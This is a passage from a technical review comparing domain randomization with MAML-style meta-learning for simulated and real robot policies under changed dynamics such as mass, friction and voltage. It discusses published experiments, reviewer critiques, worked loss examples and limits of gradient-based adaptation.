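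Gao and Sener tested the policies at 21 points during training. Each time, they drew 1,000 test tasks and measured the return after zero to five policy updates, with 20 new episodes for each update in the locomotion tests. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The results show which method performed better for each combination of training budget and number of test updates.

To compare the averages, they used Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances:

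t = (mean_DR − mean_MAML) / √(s²_DR/5 + s²_MAML/5).

They converted t into a probability that domain randomization was better. The formula in their appendix would give a low probability when domain randomization had a large lead. This is presumably a slip, since their descriptions of the average returns agree with the published conclusions. With only five seeds, the variances were large, so the ranking could be uncertain even when the averages visibly differed.

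Domain randomization stayed ahead of meta-learning throughout training on both random-physics tasks, with both PPO and TRPO. Gao and Sener suggest that useful shared structure may be harder to learn when the dynamics vary than when the goal does. This fits the earlier argument that changing the mass alters the policy gradient less than changing the direction does.

According to the appendix, TRPO-MAML used its inner step size during the test updates, but domain randomization with TRPO used a learning rate of zero, so its policy never changed. On Hopper and Walker2d with random physics, an unadapted policy therefore beat a MAML policy that had up to five updates. This is strong evidence for using domain randomization alone when the target lies within the training range.

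Some of MAML's wins are less convincing because the TRPO policy had a learning rate of zero and could not adapt at test time. On ML10, MAML's win depends on the comparison with that policy, because the appendix describes the uncertainty in the PPO comparison as too large for a definite statement. MAML's win on HalfCheetah target speed is more reliable because MAML also beat the PPO policy, which did update at test time.

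The zero rate may also help explain why MAML did better relative to domain randomization in the TRPO pair than in the PPO pair on most task sets. Gao and Sener suspect the cause is TRPO's strict limit on how far each update can change the policy. ProMP only penalizes large changes, so a noisy gradient can move its policy too far.

### Does the result depend on a small budget?

If MAML is only slower to learn, a short training run would unfairly favour domain randomization. Budget was one of several concerns in the four published NeurIPS reviews of *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (2020). One reviewer doubted that domain randomization was preferable in practice, where people use both methods because samples are scarce. Another found the claims about budget inconsistent because domain randomization seemed to benefit from more training in the locomotion tests but from fewer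 tasks in linear regression. The same reviewer asked why domain randomization did so well in this paper when earlier papers had found it clearly worse than meta-learning.

Gao and Sener replied that the two settings have different sources of error. Linear regression has an exact solution, so MAML's better objective leads to better results once there is enough data. In reinforcement learning, across a wide range of budgets, the difficulty of optimizing MAML's objective outweighs its advantage. They argued that earlier papers had each tested a single point in the trade-off. The only task set they shared with Finn and colleagues was HalfCheetah target speed, where MAML performed better in both studies.

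The reply is convincing for the random-physics tasks. The budget of 320 million steps is twice the largest that Finn and colleagues used, and more than Rothfuss and colleagues used when they introduced these two tasks. MAML might still overtake domain randomization in a much longer run, but a user with a similar budget would not reach that point.

The second reviewer also questioned the inner step size, because Finn and colleagues had used 0.1 while the submitted version of the paper tried nothing above 0.01. The published version describes a search over 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on the locomotion tasks, in which 0.01 worked best on all four. This answers the reviewer's concern, but 0.01 was the smallest value tried, so an even smaller step might have worked better.

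A reviewer argued that a well-tuned MAML should rarely do worse than domain randomization, because MAML turns into domain randomization as the inner step size approaches zero. Gao and Sener disagreed because MAML spends half of its episodes on the inner step even if that step does nothing. With a very small step, MAML would approach domain randomization trained on half the data. If tuning favored small steps, that would suggest the inner update was not helping much on these tasks.

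All four locomotion sets drew their test tasks from the training distribution. The random-physics results therefore measure interpolation and don't show how either method would handle a body twice as heavy as any in training. They also don't show the effect of changing gravity, which stayed fixed. Within the training range, they agree with the HalfCheetah scores of Song and colleagues, where domain randomization also led. They come from a better-documented experiment in which both methods had the same training data.

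### Which tasks favour MAML?

MAML gains most when tasks differ in a particular way. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, compared it with training on the average loss in linear regression, allowing one adaptation step for both. They call a task hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it, as on task A above. If there is enough adaptation data, and the hard tasks are much harder than the easy ones without being impossible, the ratio of the two methods' excess losses is roughly

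(excess loss of average training) / (excess loss of MAML) ≈ 1 + R²/r.

Excess loss is the loss above the best achievable on each task. R is the distance between the average of the best weights for the easy tasks and the average for the hard tasks, and r measures how widely the best weights for the hard tasks are spread. MAML has a large advantage if R is large and r is small, meaning that the hard tasks all need similar weights that are far from what the easy tasks need. MAML can then start near the best weights for all the hard tasks. If the hard tasks need very different weights, no starting point is close to them all.

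The two-task example is ideal for MAML because it has only one hard task. A continuous range of masses suits MAML much less, because heavy bodies of different masses need different torques, and the lightest heavy bodies are nearly the same as the heaviest light ones.

The single-joint example, with its reward of −(a/m − 1)² and inner step size of 0.1, can put a number on this. With only two masses, full MAML reduced the average loss after one step from 0.15 to 0.06. If the relative mass m instead varies uniformly from 0.7 to 1.3, the results are:

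| Training objective | Initial action | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.94 | 0.0313 | 0.0189 |
| Full MAML | 0.98 | 0.0328 | 0.0181 |

The adaptation step alone reduces domain randomization's loss by 40%, while meta-training lowers the remaining loss by only 4%. In an experiment with noisy gradients, optimization error could easily outweigh such a small advantage. MAML may help more with a walking policy, which has thousands of weights, than with one joint, but the calculation fits the results on Hopper and Walker2d.

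Collins and colleagues recommend making sure that MAML trains on hard tasks. For changed physics, this would mean including enough simulated bodies on which gradient descent improves the policy only slowly. Widening the training range does not necessarily help, because it can also move the best policy weights for the hard bodies further apart.

### Later tests of pretraining against meta-learning

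Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked the same question for policies that act on camera images or game screens. They trained one policy on many tasks together and then fine-tuned it on a new task. The closest competing method was Reptile, which is related to first-order MAML but simpler. Reptile trains on one task at a time, each time moving the initial weights part of the way towards the trained weights.

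In Coinrun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, policies were trained on up to 10,000 levels and tested on 20 others. Joint training followed by fine-tuning learned faster than Reptile, a meta-learning method, and reached a higher final score. On a simulated robot arm, with ten tasks for training and one new task at a time for testing, the two methods did equally well. On Atari games, neither had a consistent advantage over training from scratch, probably because the games have so little in common.

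These results support joint training as a strong baseline, but they are only indirect evidence about changed dynamics. Mandi and colleagues avoided tasks that differ only in friction or running direction, which they regard as easier variations of a single task, and they accept that earlier work found meta-learning effective on such variations. Fine-tuning on Coinrun also used 2 million steps per level, 500 times as many as one test update in Gao and Sener's locomotion experiments. After that much training, a starting point chosen for its performance after one or a few updates has little advantage left.

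Image classification allows a cleaner comparison of MAML with ordinary pretraining, because labelled images give much less noisy gradients than episodes do. *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (Miranda, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 21 few-shot benchmarks. Both methods used the same network and optimizer, and every model was trained until it stopped improving, which removes much of the optimization error that limited MAML's performance in the locomotion tests. The pretrained network adapted only its final layer to each new task.

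On average, pretraining did better on benchmarks with low diversity and MAML did better on those with high diversity, where diversity is the average distance between a benchmark's tasks. Both differences were small, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The two methods differed much more on some individual benchmarks than they did on average. Among the low-diversity benchmarks, pretraining beat MAML by more than a standard deviation on images of textures, and MAML beat pretraining by about as much on photographs of birds. Diversity alone is therefore a poor guide to which method to use. To decide whether adaptation training is worthwhile for a particular robot, a developer would learn more by training both ways with the same amount of simulation and comparing the returns after adaptation.

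## Where has gradient-based meta-learning succeeded?

Gradient-based meta-learning coped well with changed dynamics in four studies from 2018 to 2020. Most of these successes used a different set-up from the one in which MAML trailed domain randomization on HalfCheetah. There, MAML used a noisy gradient estimated from rewards to adjust a policy that outputs thousands of torques per episode. In the successful studies, researchers simplified the actions, replaced the rewards with a better signal, adapted a model of the dynamics instead of a policy, or used random search for the adaptation step.

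### Hitting a puck on an unknown surface

Arndt, Hazara and colleagues, in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation*, trained a robot arm to hit a hockey puck so that it stops at a target. The policy receives the target's position but not the friction of the surface. A puck that leaves the stick at speed v slides about v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. Training varied μ from 0.15 to 0.95, so the same shot could travel 6.3 times as far on the most slippery surface as on the roughest.

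The policy gets only one shot at the puck per episode, so it cannot correct itself partway through as a walking policy can. No fixed policy can do well over the whole range, so adaptation could improve results a lot. Changing the puck's mass made little difference to adaptation in the tests, possibly because mass does not appear in the formula.

The task also gives a much less noisy gradient than locomotion, because the policy outputs only two numbers per episode, while a HalfCheetah policy outputs 6,000 torques in a full episode. The two numbers roughly set the angle and strength of the swing, and a separate network turns them into a full arm movement.

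Each gradient step used 16 shots, and meta-training optimized the return after three steps. The baseline was a policy trained with PPO and domain randomization on the same ranges, then adapted with the same kind of gradient steps. Arndt and colleagues ran four simulated tests, 25 times each. Two tests had equal friction in both directions (0.15 or 0.4), inside the training range. The other two had friction of 0.2 in one direction and 0.8 in the other, which was outside the training range because the two directions never differed by more than 30% during training.

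The domain-randomization policy was better before adaptation, but the meta-trained policy was consistently better after some gradient steps. In two of the four tests, the domain-randomization policy got worse as it adapted, and in one of these, apparently the test with friction of 0.4, the decline began at the first step. Repeated runs of the domain-randomization policy drifted apart because each learned from its own random shots, and some reached settings where the swing network is less reliable. The meta-trained runs stayed close together even after ten steps.

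The step size may partly explain why the domain-randomization policy became unstable. Arndt and colleagues updated both policies with the step size learned in meta-training, about 0.02, which could be too large for a policy that was not meta-trained. The update also divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so 16 shots with nearly equal rewards change the weights about as much as 16 shots with very different rewards. A smaller step might have kept the domain-randomization policy stable, but it would have adapted more slowly.

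Results on the real arm were similar to those in simulation, though the test covered two pucks with only three runs per puck, each with four gradient steps (64 shots). The domain-randomization policy again started out better. With the low-friction puck, both policies hit much too hard at first, so the gradient had an obvious direction, and the domain-randomization policy improved for a few steps before getting worse. With the higher-friction puck, the domain-randomization policy did not improve at all, and the researchers had to stop one run because the swings had become unsuitable. The meta-trained policy improved or levelled off with both pucks.

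### Adapting without a reward signal

MAML needs to measure rewards in the target dynamics, and a robot outside the laboratory may have no way to measure how far it has walked. Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *NoRML*, removed this requirement. Their inner update is

θ′ = θ + θ_offset + α Σ A_ψ(s, a, s′) ∇ log π_θ(a | s),

where the sum runs over all the observed transitions from a state s and action a to a next state s′. An ordinary policy gradient would have the advantage in place of A_ψ, meaning how much better an action turned out than expected. NoRML uses a small neural network with weights ψ instead. Meta-training adjusts θ, ψ and the offset together to raise the actual return after the update, so it needs rewards in the simulator but not in the target.

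The learned function suits changed dynamics because it receives the next state. A heavier body moves less than usual after a given torque, and the network can respond directly to that difference. Meta-training can make the response as strong as needed.

The offset is the same for every task. It separates the initial policy, which collects data, from the starting point for adaptation, so the initial policy can explore widely without making the adapted policy erratic.

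Yang and colleagues compared NoRML with MAML and domain randomization on two standard control tasks, using 25 episodes for adaptation. For domain randomization, they ran the same code with the inner step and the offset set to zero. The test tasks came from the training distribution, so the comparison did not measure extrapolation.

In the first task, a cart had to balance a pole for 500 time steps while its angle sensor was off by up to 10 degrees in either direction. NoRML and MAML both reached the maximum return of 500, and NoRML learned faster. Domain randomization could not solve the task. This is close to a worst case for domain randomization with a memoryless policy, which cannot distinguish a tilted pole from a biased sensor. The task changes only what the policy observes, so it is not strictly a test of changed dynamics.

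The second task was a HalfCheetah whose two hip torques might be swapped, as a wiring error could do. NoRML learned faster than MAML and reached a clearly higher return. It adapted reasonably well from a single episode, while MAML needed at least five. But domain randomization reached about the same final return as NoRML, so it must also have beaten MAML's. NoRML's advantage over domain randomization was a steadier gait, with less rocking of the body.

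Meta-training included both possible wirings, so the policy only had to recognize which one it had. This is much easier than adjusting to a wiring it had not seen in training.

*Unsupervised Meta-Testing with Conditional Neural Processes for Hybrid Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ada and Ugur, 2025) extends NoRML to a Walker2d with random physics. Mass, inertia and friction range from about 0.30 to 3.4 times normal, and joint damping from 0.46 to 2.2 times. Its method, UMCNP, trains a network on stored meta-training data to predict next states in a new environment from a few observed transitions. At test time, UMCNP uses one real episode to generate 24 simulated ones, then applies NoRML's update to all 25.

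| Method | Adaptation data | Mean return on Walker2d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| NoRML | 10 time steps | 1,566 ± 309 |
| NoRML | 1 episode | 1,609 ± 317 |
| NoRML | 25 episodes | 1,755 ± 371 |
| UMCNP | 1 episode | 1,845 ± 339 |

The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. Ten time steps gave almost 90% of the return that 25 episodes gave, which suggests that the initial weights and the shared offset may account for most of the return. A score without any adaptation would settle this, but the published table doesn't include one. The gain was much clearer on the cart and pole, where, with five time steps of data, UMCNP averaged 424 and NoRML averaged 145.

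Ada and Ugur chose wide ranges because NoRML was not significantly better than domain randomization on narrower ranges or when only body mass varied. They write that such cases "do not require sophisticated adaptation methods". This agrees with the HalfCheetah and Walker2d comparisons, in which policies trained only for average return did well.

### Adapting a model of the dynamics

GrBAL, the gradient-based adaptive learner, applies MAML to a network that predicts the next state. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat every moment as a possible new task, since a leg can break or the ground can change at any time. At each time step the robot does the following:

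1. It takes the last M transitions, with M = 32 on HalfCheetah and 16 on Ant.
2. It makes one gradient step from the meta-trained weights θ to reduce the model's prediction error on those transitions.
3. It uses the adjusted model to simulate many candidate action sequences, 2,500 of them on HalfCheetah, each 15 steps long, and favours those with the highest predicted reward.
4. It carries out the first action of the resulting plan, resets the weights to θ and starts again.

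Written out, step 2 is

θ′ = θ + α ∇ (1/M) Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a),

with the sum over the last M transitions. Meta-training takes M + K consecutive transitions from stored experience, adjusts the model on the first M, and changes θ so that the adjusted model predicts the next K well. Adaptation needs less than a second of data and no measured rewards.

The simulated tests included several conditions outside the training distribution:

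| Body | Variation in meta-training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | one joint without power | a joint that always worked in training, or a switch between disabled joints during the episode |
| HalfCheetah | gentle slopes, up or down | a steep hill, up and then down |
| HalfCheetah | floating blocks with random damping and friction | one random set of blocks |
| Ant | one crippled leg | a leg that always worked in training, or a failure during the episode |

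One baseline was a TRPO policy trained across the same environments, which amounts to domain randomization, though no baseline has that name. The others were policy-gradient MAML, a model with fixed weights, and a model that took the same kind of gradient step at every time step but was not meta-trained.

GrBAL beat all four comparison methods when each method had only 1.5 to 3 hours of simulated experience for training. On the floating blocks and on the Ant whose leg failed during the episode, it beat a fixed model trained with unlimited data from the test environment. The TRPO policy did badly mainly because it had too little training data, so this result is weak evidence about how well domain randomization handles a leg failure.

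Nagabandi and colleagues also trained the two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and MAML, until they stopped improving. GrBAL still did at least as well as TRPO. MAML's final return was about equal to GrBAL's on the HalfCheetah with a disabled joint and higher than GrBAL's on the crippled Ant. MAML must therefore have beaten TRPO on the Ant, a rare case of policy-gradient MAML doing better than an equivalent of domain randomization under changed dynamics. The paper reports that the policy-gradient methods used 1,000 times as much data as GrBAL, but it also gives totals of about two days for them and 1.5 to 3 hours for GrBAL, a factor of only 16 to 32.

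The most useful comparison for judging meta-training is between GrBAL and the ordinary adapting model, because both adapt by gradient descent on recent data and differ mainly in how their initial weights were trained. The ordinary model did worse than GrBAL throughout, and when the dynamics changed quickly, it did worse than even the model that never adapted.

On a real six-legged robot, GrBAL learned from about 30 minutes of random movement on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf). Adaptation brought no clear benefit on those surfaces. Over 12 combinations of surface and path, GrBAL followed the path more closely than the fixed model in five, less closely in six, and tied in one. But it did much better than the fixed model when the robot was missing a leg, climbing a slope, using a wrong position estimate or pulling a load, none of which had occurred in training. These hardware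 tests did not include a domain-randomization policy for comparison.

Wider training still helped in another simulated test, where a robot arm had to cope with an external force. The model trained on the widest range of forces did best, and the model trained without any such force did worst. A further limit, according to Nagabandi and Clavera (2019) in *Robots that learn to adapt*, is that the robot does no better on its hundredth encounter with a situation than on its first, because the weights always return to the same starting point.

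### Later work on adapting models

Researchers still use gradient-based meta-learning. *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC via Meta-Learning* (2025) uses MAML and simulated robots that differ in mass, friction or motor delay to train a network that corrects a robot's existing dynamics model. *MetaKoopman* (2026) uses GrBAL, set to adapt from 16 time steps, as one baseline for predicting dynamics under distribution shift.

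Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested gradient-based adaptation without meta-training. They trained a model of the dynamics and rewards on a Walker2d with 20 different motor strengths, as in domain randomization, then adapted it with one gradient step per time step on data from three episodes of random actions. Its return fell as it adapted. In a separate test with a fixed dataset and up to 10,000 gradient steps, performance collapsed, even for a model that received the true motor strength as an input. That model did not need to infer the motor strength, so the extra steps probably fitted noise.

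CLAW, the paper's own method, did much better on the same three episodes. It trains a second network that takes the new data and outputs a small correction to the model's weights, with no gradient steps at test time. These results support preparing a model for adaptation, but not MAML in particular, since none of the gradient baselines was trained with MAML. CLAW also learns corrections only for environments used in training.

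### A walking robot with a weak battery

Song, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning*, adapted a policy on a real Minitaur robot with the evolution-strategies version of MAML. In the main test they lowered the battery voltage from 16.8 to 10 volts and attached 500 grams, about 8% of the robot's mass, to its right side. The weaker motors and the uneven load made the robot veer to the right.

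Adaptation took 50 three-second episodes, or 150 seconds of walking. In each of five rounds, the robot tried ten random changes to the policy's weights, one episode per change, and kept the version with the highest return. The return doubled, and the robot walked farther and straighter. In a second test, tennis balls replaced its rubber feet to make it slip, and adaptation again increased the distance it walked.

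With a fixed budget of episodes, running each candidate several times and averaging the results leaves fewer candidates to try. Averaging also assumes that errors cancel out, which they may not on a real robot, because its motors heat up and its battery drains during the trial. Trying more candidates also makes a single fall less harmful, since the robot doesn't choose the candidate that fell.

The appendix of *Rapidly Adaptable Legged Robots via Evolutionary Meta-Learning* proves that the search tolerates a limited number of such disastrous episodes per round, given enough candidates. For a policy with only ten weights and five rounds, the proof's condition works out to more than 10¹⁰⁰ candidates per round. The search worked on the robot with ten candidates, but the theorem does not explain why.

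The 10-volt supply was well below the training range of 14.8 to 16.8 volts, but training had also varied motor strength from 70% to 100%. If torque is roughly proportional to voltage, 10 volts leaves about 60% of full torque, close to the 62% left by the weakest combination in training. Training also included bodies with 150% of normal mass, so the policy had met worse ratios of motor strength to weight. However, low voltage also reduces the motors' top speed, which the motor-strength setting may not reproduce, and training had never moved the robot's centre of mass, as the off-centre load did.

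One baseline was a domain-randomization policy, also trained with evolution strategies. It performed about as well as the meta-trained policy before adaptation, and much worse than the meta-trained policy after adaptation. But the domain-randomization policy was not adapted. Since the two policies started out about equal, the same adaptation search might have improved it too, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from meta-training.

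Policy-gradient MAML also had 50 episodes, split between two gradient steps. It started at a similar level but did not improve with the weak battery and got worse with the slippery feet. It also did not improve in simulated tests over the training range or at its extremes. Plain domain randomization was the strongest of the policies trained with policy gradients in both simulated tests. Song, Yang and colleagues attribute MAML's failure to noisy gradients and suggest that changed dynamics may be harder for this kind of MAML than changed rewards.

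### Conditions the successes share

| Study | Change in the tests | Adaptation data | Domain randomization as a baseline | Target inside the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arndt and colleagues | puck friction | 16 shots per gradient step | yes, and it also adapted | in two of four simulated tests |
| Yang and colleagues | sensor bias, swapped torques | 25 episodes, or as few as one | yes | yes |
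| Nagabandi and colleagues | disabled joints and legs, terrain | last 16 or 32 time steps | a TRPO policy trained across environments | in some tests |
| Song, Yang and colleagues | low voltage with a side load, slippery feet | 50 episodes (150 seconds) | yes, without adaptation | no for the voltage and load position |

A clear adaptation signal seems to matter more than the amount of data. GrBAL compares predicted and observed states at every time step, and NoRML's learned function also uses the next state. The puck policy adapts from rewards, but it has to choose only two numbers per shot. The Minitaur search also uses rewards, but it only has to find a better candidate, not estimate a gradient. Ordinary policy-gradient MAML lacks these advantages. It trailed domain randomization on the HalfCheetah with swapped torques and failed to adapt the Minitaur, though its success on the crippled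 Ant shows that it can work with enough meta-training.

The change in dynamics also has to make different behaviour worthwhile. A policy can compensate for a slightly heavier body by reacting to its own errors, but that isn't enough for a crippled leg, which calls for a new gait, or a more slippery surface, which calls for a softer shot. That may be why MAML did well on the crippled Ant but not on the Hopper and Walker2d with random physics.

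The evidence is most limited for large changes in mass or gravity. Of the four studies, only the puck and Minitaur studies compared meta-learning with an explicit domain-randomization baseline outside the training range, and neither changed gravity or tested a total robot mass outside that range.

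## Why do both methods fail when the change is large?

Domain randomization fails under a large change because training never covered that change and the trained policy cannot adjust. MAML can adjust the policy, but it has only a few gradient steps to do so and must learn from data that a failing policy collects.

### How a randomized policy falls

Domain randomization maximizes average return only over dynamics from the training distribution p(ξ). If training covers masses from 70% to 130% of the nominal value, p is zero at 200%, so the return at double mass contributes nothing to the objective or its gradient. Two policies can have equal returns across the training range but perform very differently at double mass, and training does not favour the better one.

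A network's outputs usually change gradually with its inputs, so a policy can still work slightly beyond its training range. In a balancing task, however, this gradual change can end in a fall. Suppose a body's tilt grows by 10% per control step if the motors do nothing, and the policy's corrective torque removes 20% of the tilt at normal mass. Each step then multiplies the tilt by 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and the body returns to upright. At k times the mass, the tilt still grows by 10% per step without correction, but the same torque has only 1/k of its effect, so the factor becomes 1.1 − 0.2/k.

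| Mass | 70% | 100% | 130% | 200% | 250% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt after one step, relative to before | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The tilt shrinks everywhere in the training range. At double mass it stops shrinking, and at 250% mass it grows by 2% per step. At that rate, a tilt of 0.02 radians would pass Hopper's limit of 0.2 radians after 117 steps, or 0.94 seconds. Extra mass weakens the correction, whereas stronger gravity makes the body topple faster. In this example, the tilt again stops shrinking at 200% gravity, but at 250% it grows by 5% per step.

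Stronger corrections would prevent the fall if the motors could supply them. But a memoryless policy always responds the same way to the same posture and velocity, so it repeats a correction that was too weak. As the tilt grows, the body also reaches postures that never occurred in training. No reward has shaped the network's output for these postures, so the torque may even push the wrong way.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, recorded this kind of sudden failure in simulation. They applied a single ordinary training update to trained policies, without changing the physics, and compared successful and failing episodes that started from the same original policy. Both usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the simulated body in the failing episode made a misstep. Walker2d then fell, ending the episode, while HalfCheetah got stuck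 in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

Rahn and colleagues found that policies with similar average returns differed greatly in how often they failed. On Hopper, one policy's curved gait was sometimes faster than another's upright gait but much less stable. Domain randomization does not favor either of two such gaits unless the training range includes dynamics under which one of them fails. Rahn and colleagues suggest that this fragility could also cause problems when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot, but they did not test changed physics.

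### Why a few gradient steps may not help

A MAML policy must first run in the target dynamics without adaptation, but its training objective does not reward good performance at that stage. If the simulated body is heavy, it may fall at once in every episode. Policy-gradient methods learn from differences between episodes, so 20 attempts that all end in the same kind of fall contain little information about how to walk. The short episodes also provide less data. If each lasts 25 steps, 20 episodes yield 500 state-action pairs, compared with 4,000 if each lasts 200 steps.

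The reward can even favour falling. On the Ant target-speed task, Finn and colleagues added a bonus for every time step to keep the ant from ending its episodes. Without it, an ant that could not yet match the target speed could presumably avoid further penalties by falling and ending the episode.

Full-length episodes do not guarantee a good gradient either. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from smaller samples. At about 2,000 pairs, a usual amount for one update, the estimates agreed poorly with the true gradient, and some had zero or negative correlation with it. These results are for a simulated humanoid, and the estimates for Hopper and Walker2d were slightly better.

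The agents of Ilyas and colleagues still improved because an ordinary training run makes many updates, and some of the errors cancel. A MAML policy that takes one to five steps benefits much less from this cancellation. Finn and colleagues used 4,000 pairs per step, which would reduce the error by only about 30% compared with 2,000.

Even an exact gradient step may be too short. *When MAML Can Adapt Fast and How to Assist When It Cannot* (2019) analyses a simple quadratic model in which one step covers a fraction α of the distance to the new task's optimum, where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, three steps cover 27% of the distance. That may be enough for a nearby task, but a distant one needs many more steps or a larger step size.

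### The two-task example outside the training range

The two-task example shows how larger steps can go wrong. Each task has the loss Q(x − x*)²/2, so a step of size 0.2 multiplies the error x − x* by 1 − 0.2Q. The training tasks had curvatures Q of 1 and 4. Domain randomization started at x = 0.8 and full MAML at x = 0.2.

If the new task has a curvature of 12, the factor is 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so every step overshoots the optimum and makes the error 40% larger. The loss nearly doubles each time. Steps of size 0.2 diverge for any curvature above 10, whichever method supplied the starting point. A step size of 0.1 would leave only 20% of the error after each step on this task, but on the training task with curvature 1 it would make progress half as fast as a step size of 0.2.

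The single-joint example overshot in the same way on a very light body. With its step size of 0.1, gradient steps diverge when the body's mass is below about 32% of normal. On a very heavy body they converge, but slowly.

A new task can also have a familiar curvature but an optimum far outside the range of the training tasks, which was 0 to 1. With a curvature of 1, the results are:

| New optimum | Method | Starting error | Loss before adaptation | After one step | After five steps |
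|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Domain randomization | 2.2 | 2.42 | 1.55 | 0.26 |
| 3 | Full MAML | 2.8 | 3.92 | 2.51 | 0.42 |
| −2 | Domain randomization | 2.8 | 3.92 | 2.51 | 0.42 |
| −2 | Full MAML | 2.2 | 2.42 | 1.55 | 0.26 |

Domain randomization starts closer to the new optimum when it moves to 3, and MAML starts closer when it moves to −2. Each gradient step then removes 20% of the error for both methods. MAML's training placed its starting point nearer the low-curvature task, which helps only if the new optimum lies in that direction. MAML might gain more in a neural network, where the starting weights can also affect how quickly gradient steps reduce the error.

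Gradient descent still works on the new tasks, but adaptation is no longer fast. MAML's average loss on the two training tasks was 0.032 after one gradient update. Reaching that loss on either new task takes 10 updates from the better starting point and 11 from the worse one. At 4,000 simulator steps per update, 11 updates take 44,000 steps, or about 37 minutes for a robot that acts every 0.05 seconds.

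Noisy adaptation data also move MAML's best starting point. Collins and colleagues derive a formula for that starting point in linear regression with a limited number of adaptation samples. For the two training tasks above and ten samples, it gives 0.51 instead of 0.2. Sampling noise causes larger errors on the high-curvature task, so MAML has to start closer to that task's optimum. For the new optimum at −2, this would remove about half of MAML's head start.

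MAML's starting point might explain why it did best relative to domain randomization at 200% in Song and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests. In the single-joint example with training masses of 50% and 150%, MAML's initial torque was 1.20 and domain randomization's was 0.60. At double mass the joint needs a torque of 2, so MAML would do better even without adapting, with a reward of −0.16 compared with −0.49 for domain randomization. But when the training masses varied continuously from 70% to 130%, the two initial torques were nearly equal, and the rewards at double mass would be −0.26 for MAML and −0.28 for domain randomization.

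### Does gradient descent keep improving on any task?

The main argument for MAML under a large shift is that gradient descent can continue until the policy works. A recurrent network that has learned its own way of adapting has no such guarantee, because its learned rule may not work outside the training range. Finn and Levine (2017) supported this argument in *Meta-Learning and Universality* with experiments and a proof that a sufficiently deep network can, after one gradient step, approximate any function of its training examples and test input. In principle, relying on gradient descent therefore does not limit what a meta-learner can learn to do.

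In one experiment, MAML learned to fit sine curves from five points each. Finn and Levine trained it on amplitudes from 0.1 to 5, then tested it on amplitudes from 5 to 10 and shifted the range of phases. It fit the new curves better than two meta-learners with learned update rules. Meta-training used five gradient steps, but further steps improved the fit, especially outside the training range.

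The sine-curve result is weak evidence about walking robots. The five points on a sine curve are correct no matter how bad the network's prediction is, and a larger squared error produces a larger gradient. But a walking policy collects its own data, so a worse policy can get less informative data.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) applies the argument to reinforcement learning. It describes gradient descent as "a well-defined and consistent learning process that has a guarantee of improvement". It also states that meta-training loses much of its benefit when a task is too far from the training tasks.

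That guarantee has conditions. Let ĝ be the estimated gradient of the return J, and let L be the greatest rate at which the true gradient changes as the weights θ change. A step to θ′ = θ + αĝ then satisfies

J(θ′) ≥ J(θ) + α ĝ·∇J(θ) − (L/2) α² |ĝ|².

The second term on the right is the expected gain if the slope stays the same, and the last term is the most that curvature can reduce that gain. With an exact gradient, the return must rise if α is below 2/L and the gradient is not zero. In the two-task example, L equals Q, so the limit on Q is 10 at a step size of 0.2.

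Noise in the gradient estimate lowers this limit. Suppose the estimate is correct on average and has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the true gradient. Its squared length is then about 11 times that of the true gradient, so the largest step guaranteed to raise the expected return is about one eleventh as large.

If a robot must not get worse, improvement on average is not enough. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) proved that common kinds of policy can improve at every update with high probability if the algorithm chooses the step size and the number of episodes together. But if the possible error in the estimated gradient is larger than the estimate, the true gradient might point the opposite way, and no step is safe. MAML normally fixes the step size and the number of episodes before it has any data from the target.

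### Is the return smooth enough?

For some systems, no finite L exists. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies chaotic systems, where small differences between trajectories grow exponentially. If these differences grow faster than the discount factor shrinks later rewards, the return can be too jagged to have a gradient. At the common discount factor of 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough.

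Wang and colleagues measured Hopper's return at closely spaced settings of the policy's weights. With a discount factor of 0.8, the returns lay almost on a straight line, but at 0.99 they looked non-differentiable. The policies had random weights and the task was to stay high rather than run, so the return may vary more smoothly for policies trained to run.

They also note that the return is smooth if episodes are finite and the dynamics are differentiable. Even then, L can be very large. If differences grow by 2% per step, as in the balancing example at 250% mass, they become about 52 times as large in 200 steps. Ending an episode when the body falls adds further jumps, according to *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022).

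Ilyas and colleagues got a more favourable result. Their humanoid's return looked jagged when they estimated it from a few episodes but fairly smooth when they used many. The results probably differ because their policies chose actions partly at random, which averages out sharp changes in return, while Wang and colleagues and Rahn and colleagues measured returns with deterministic actions. MAML's inner loop also uses random actions, so a jagged return may hinder it less than a lack of data.

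Some targets can still be hard to reach even when the problem is smooth. *Meta-Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2024) studies MAML on linear systems with quadratic costs, which are mathematically much better behaved than walking. It proves that the learned controller is stable and close to the best controller for each task, within an error that depends on how much the tasks differ.

### Tests of continued adaptation

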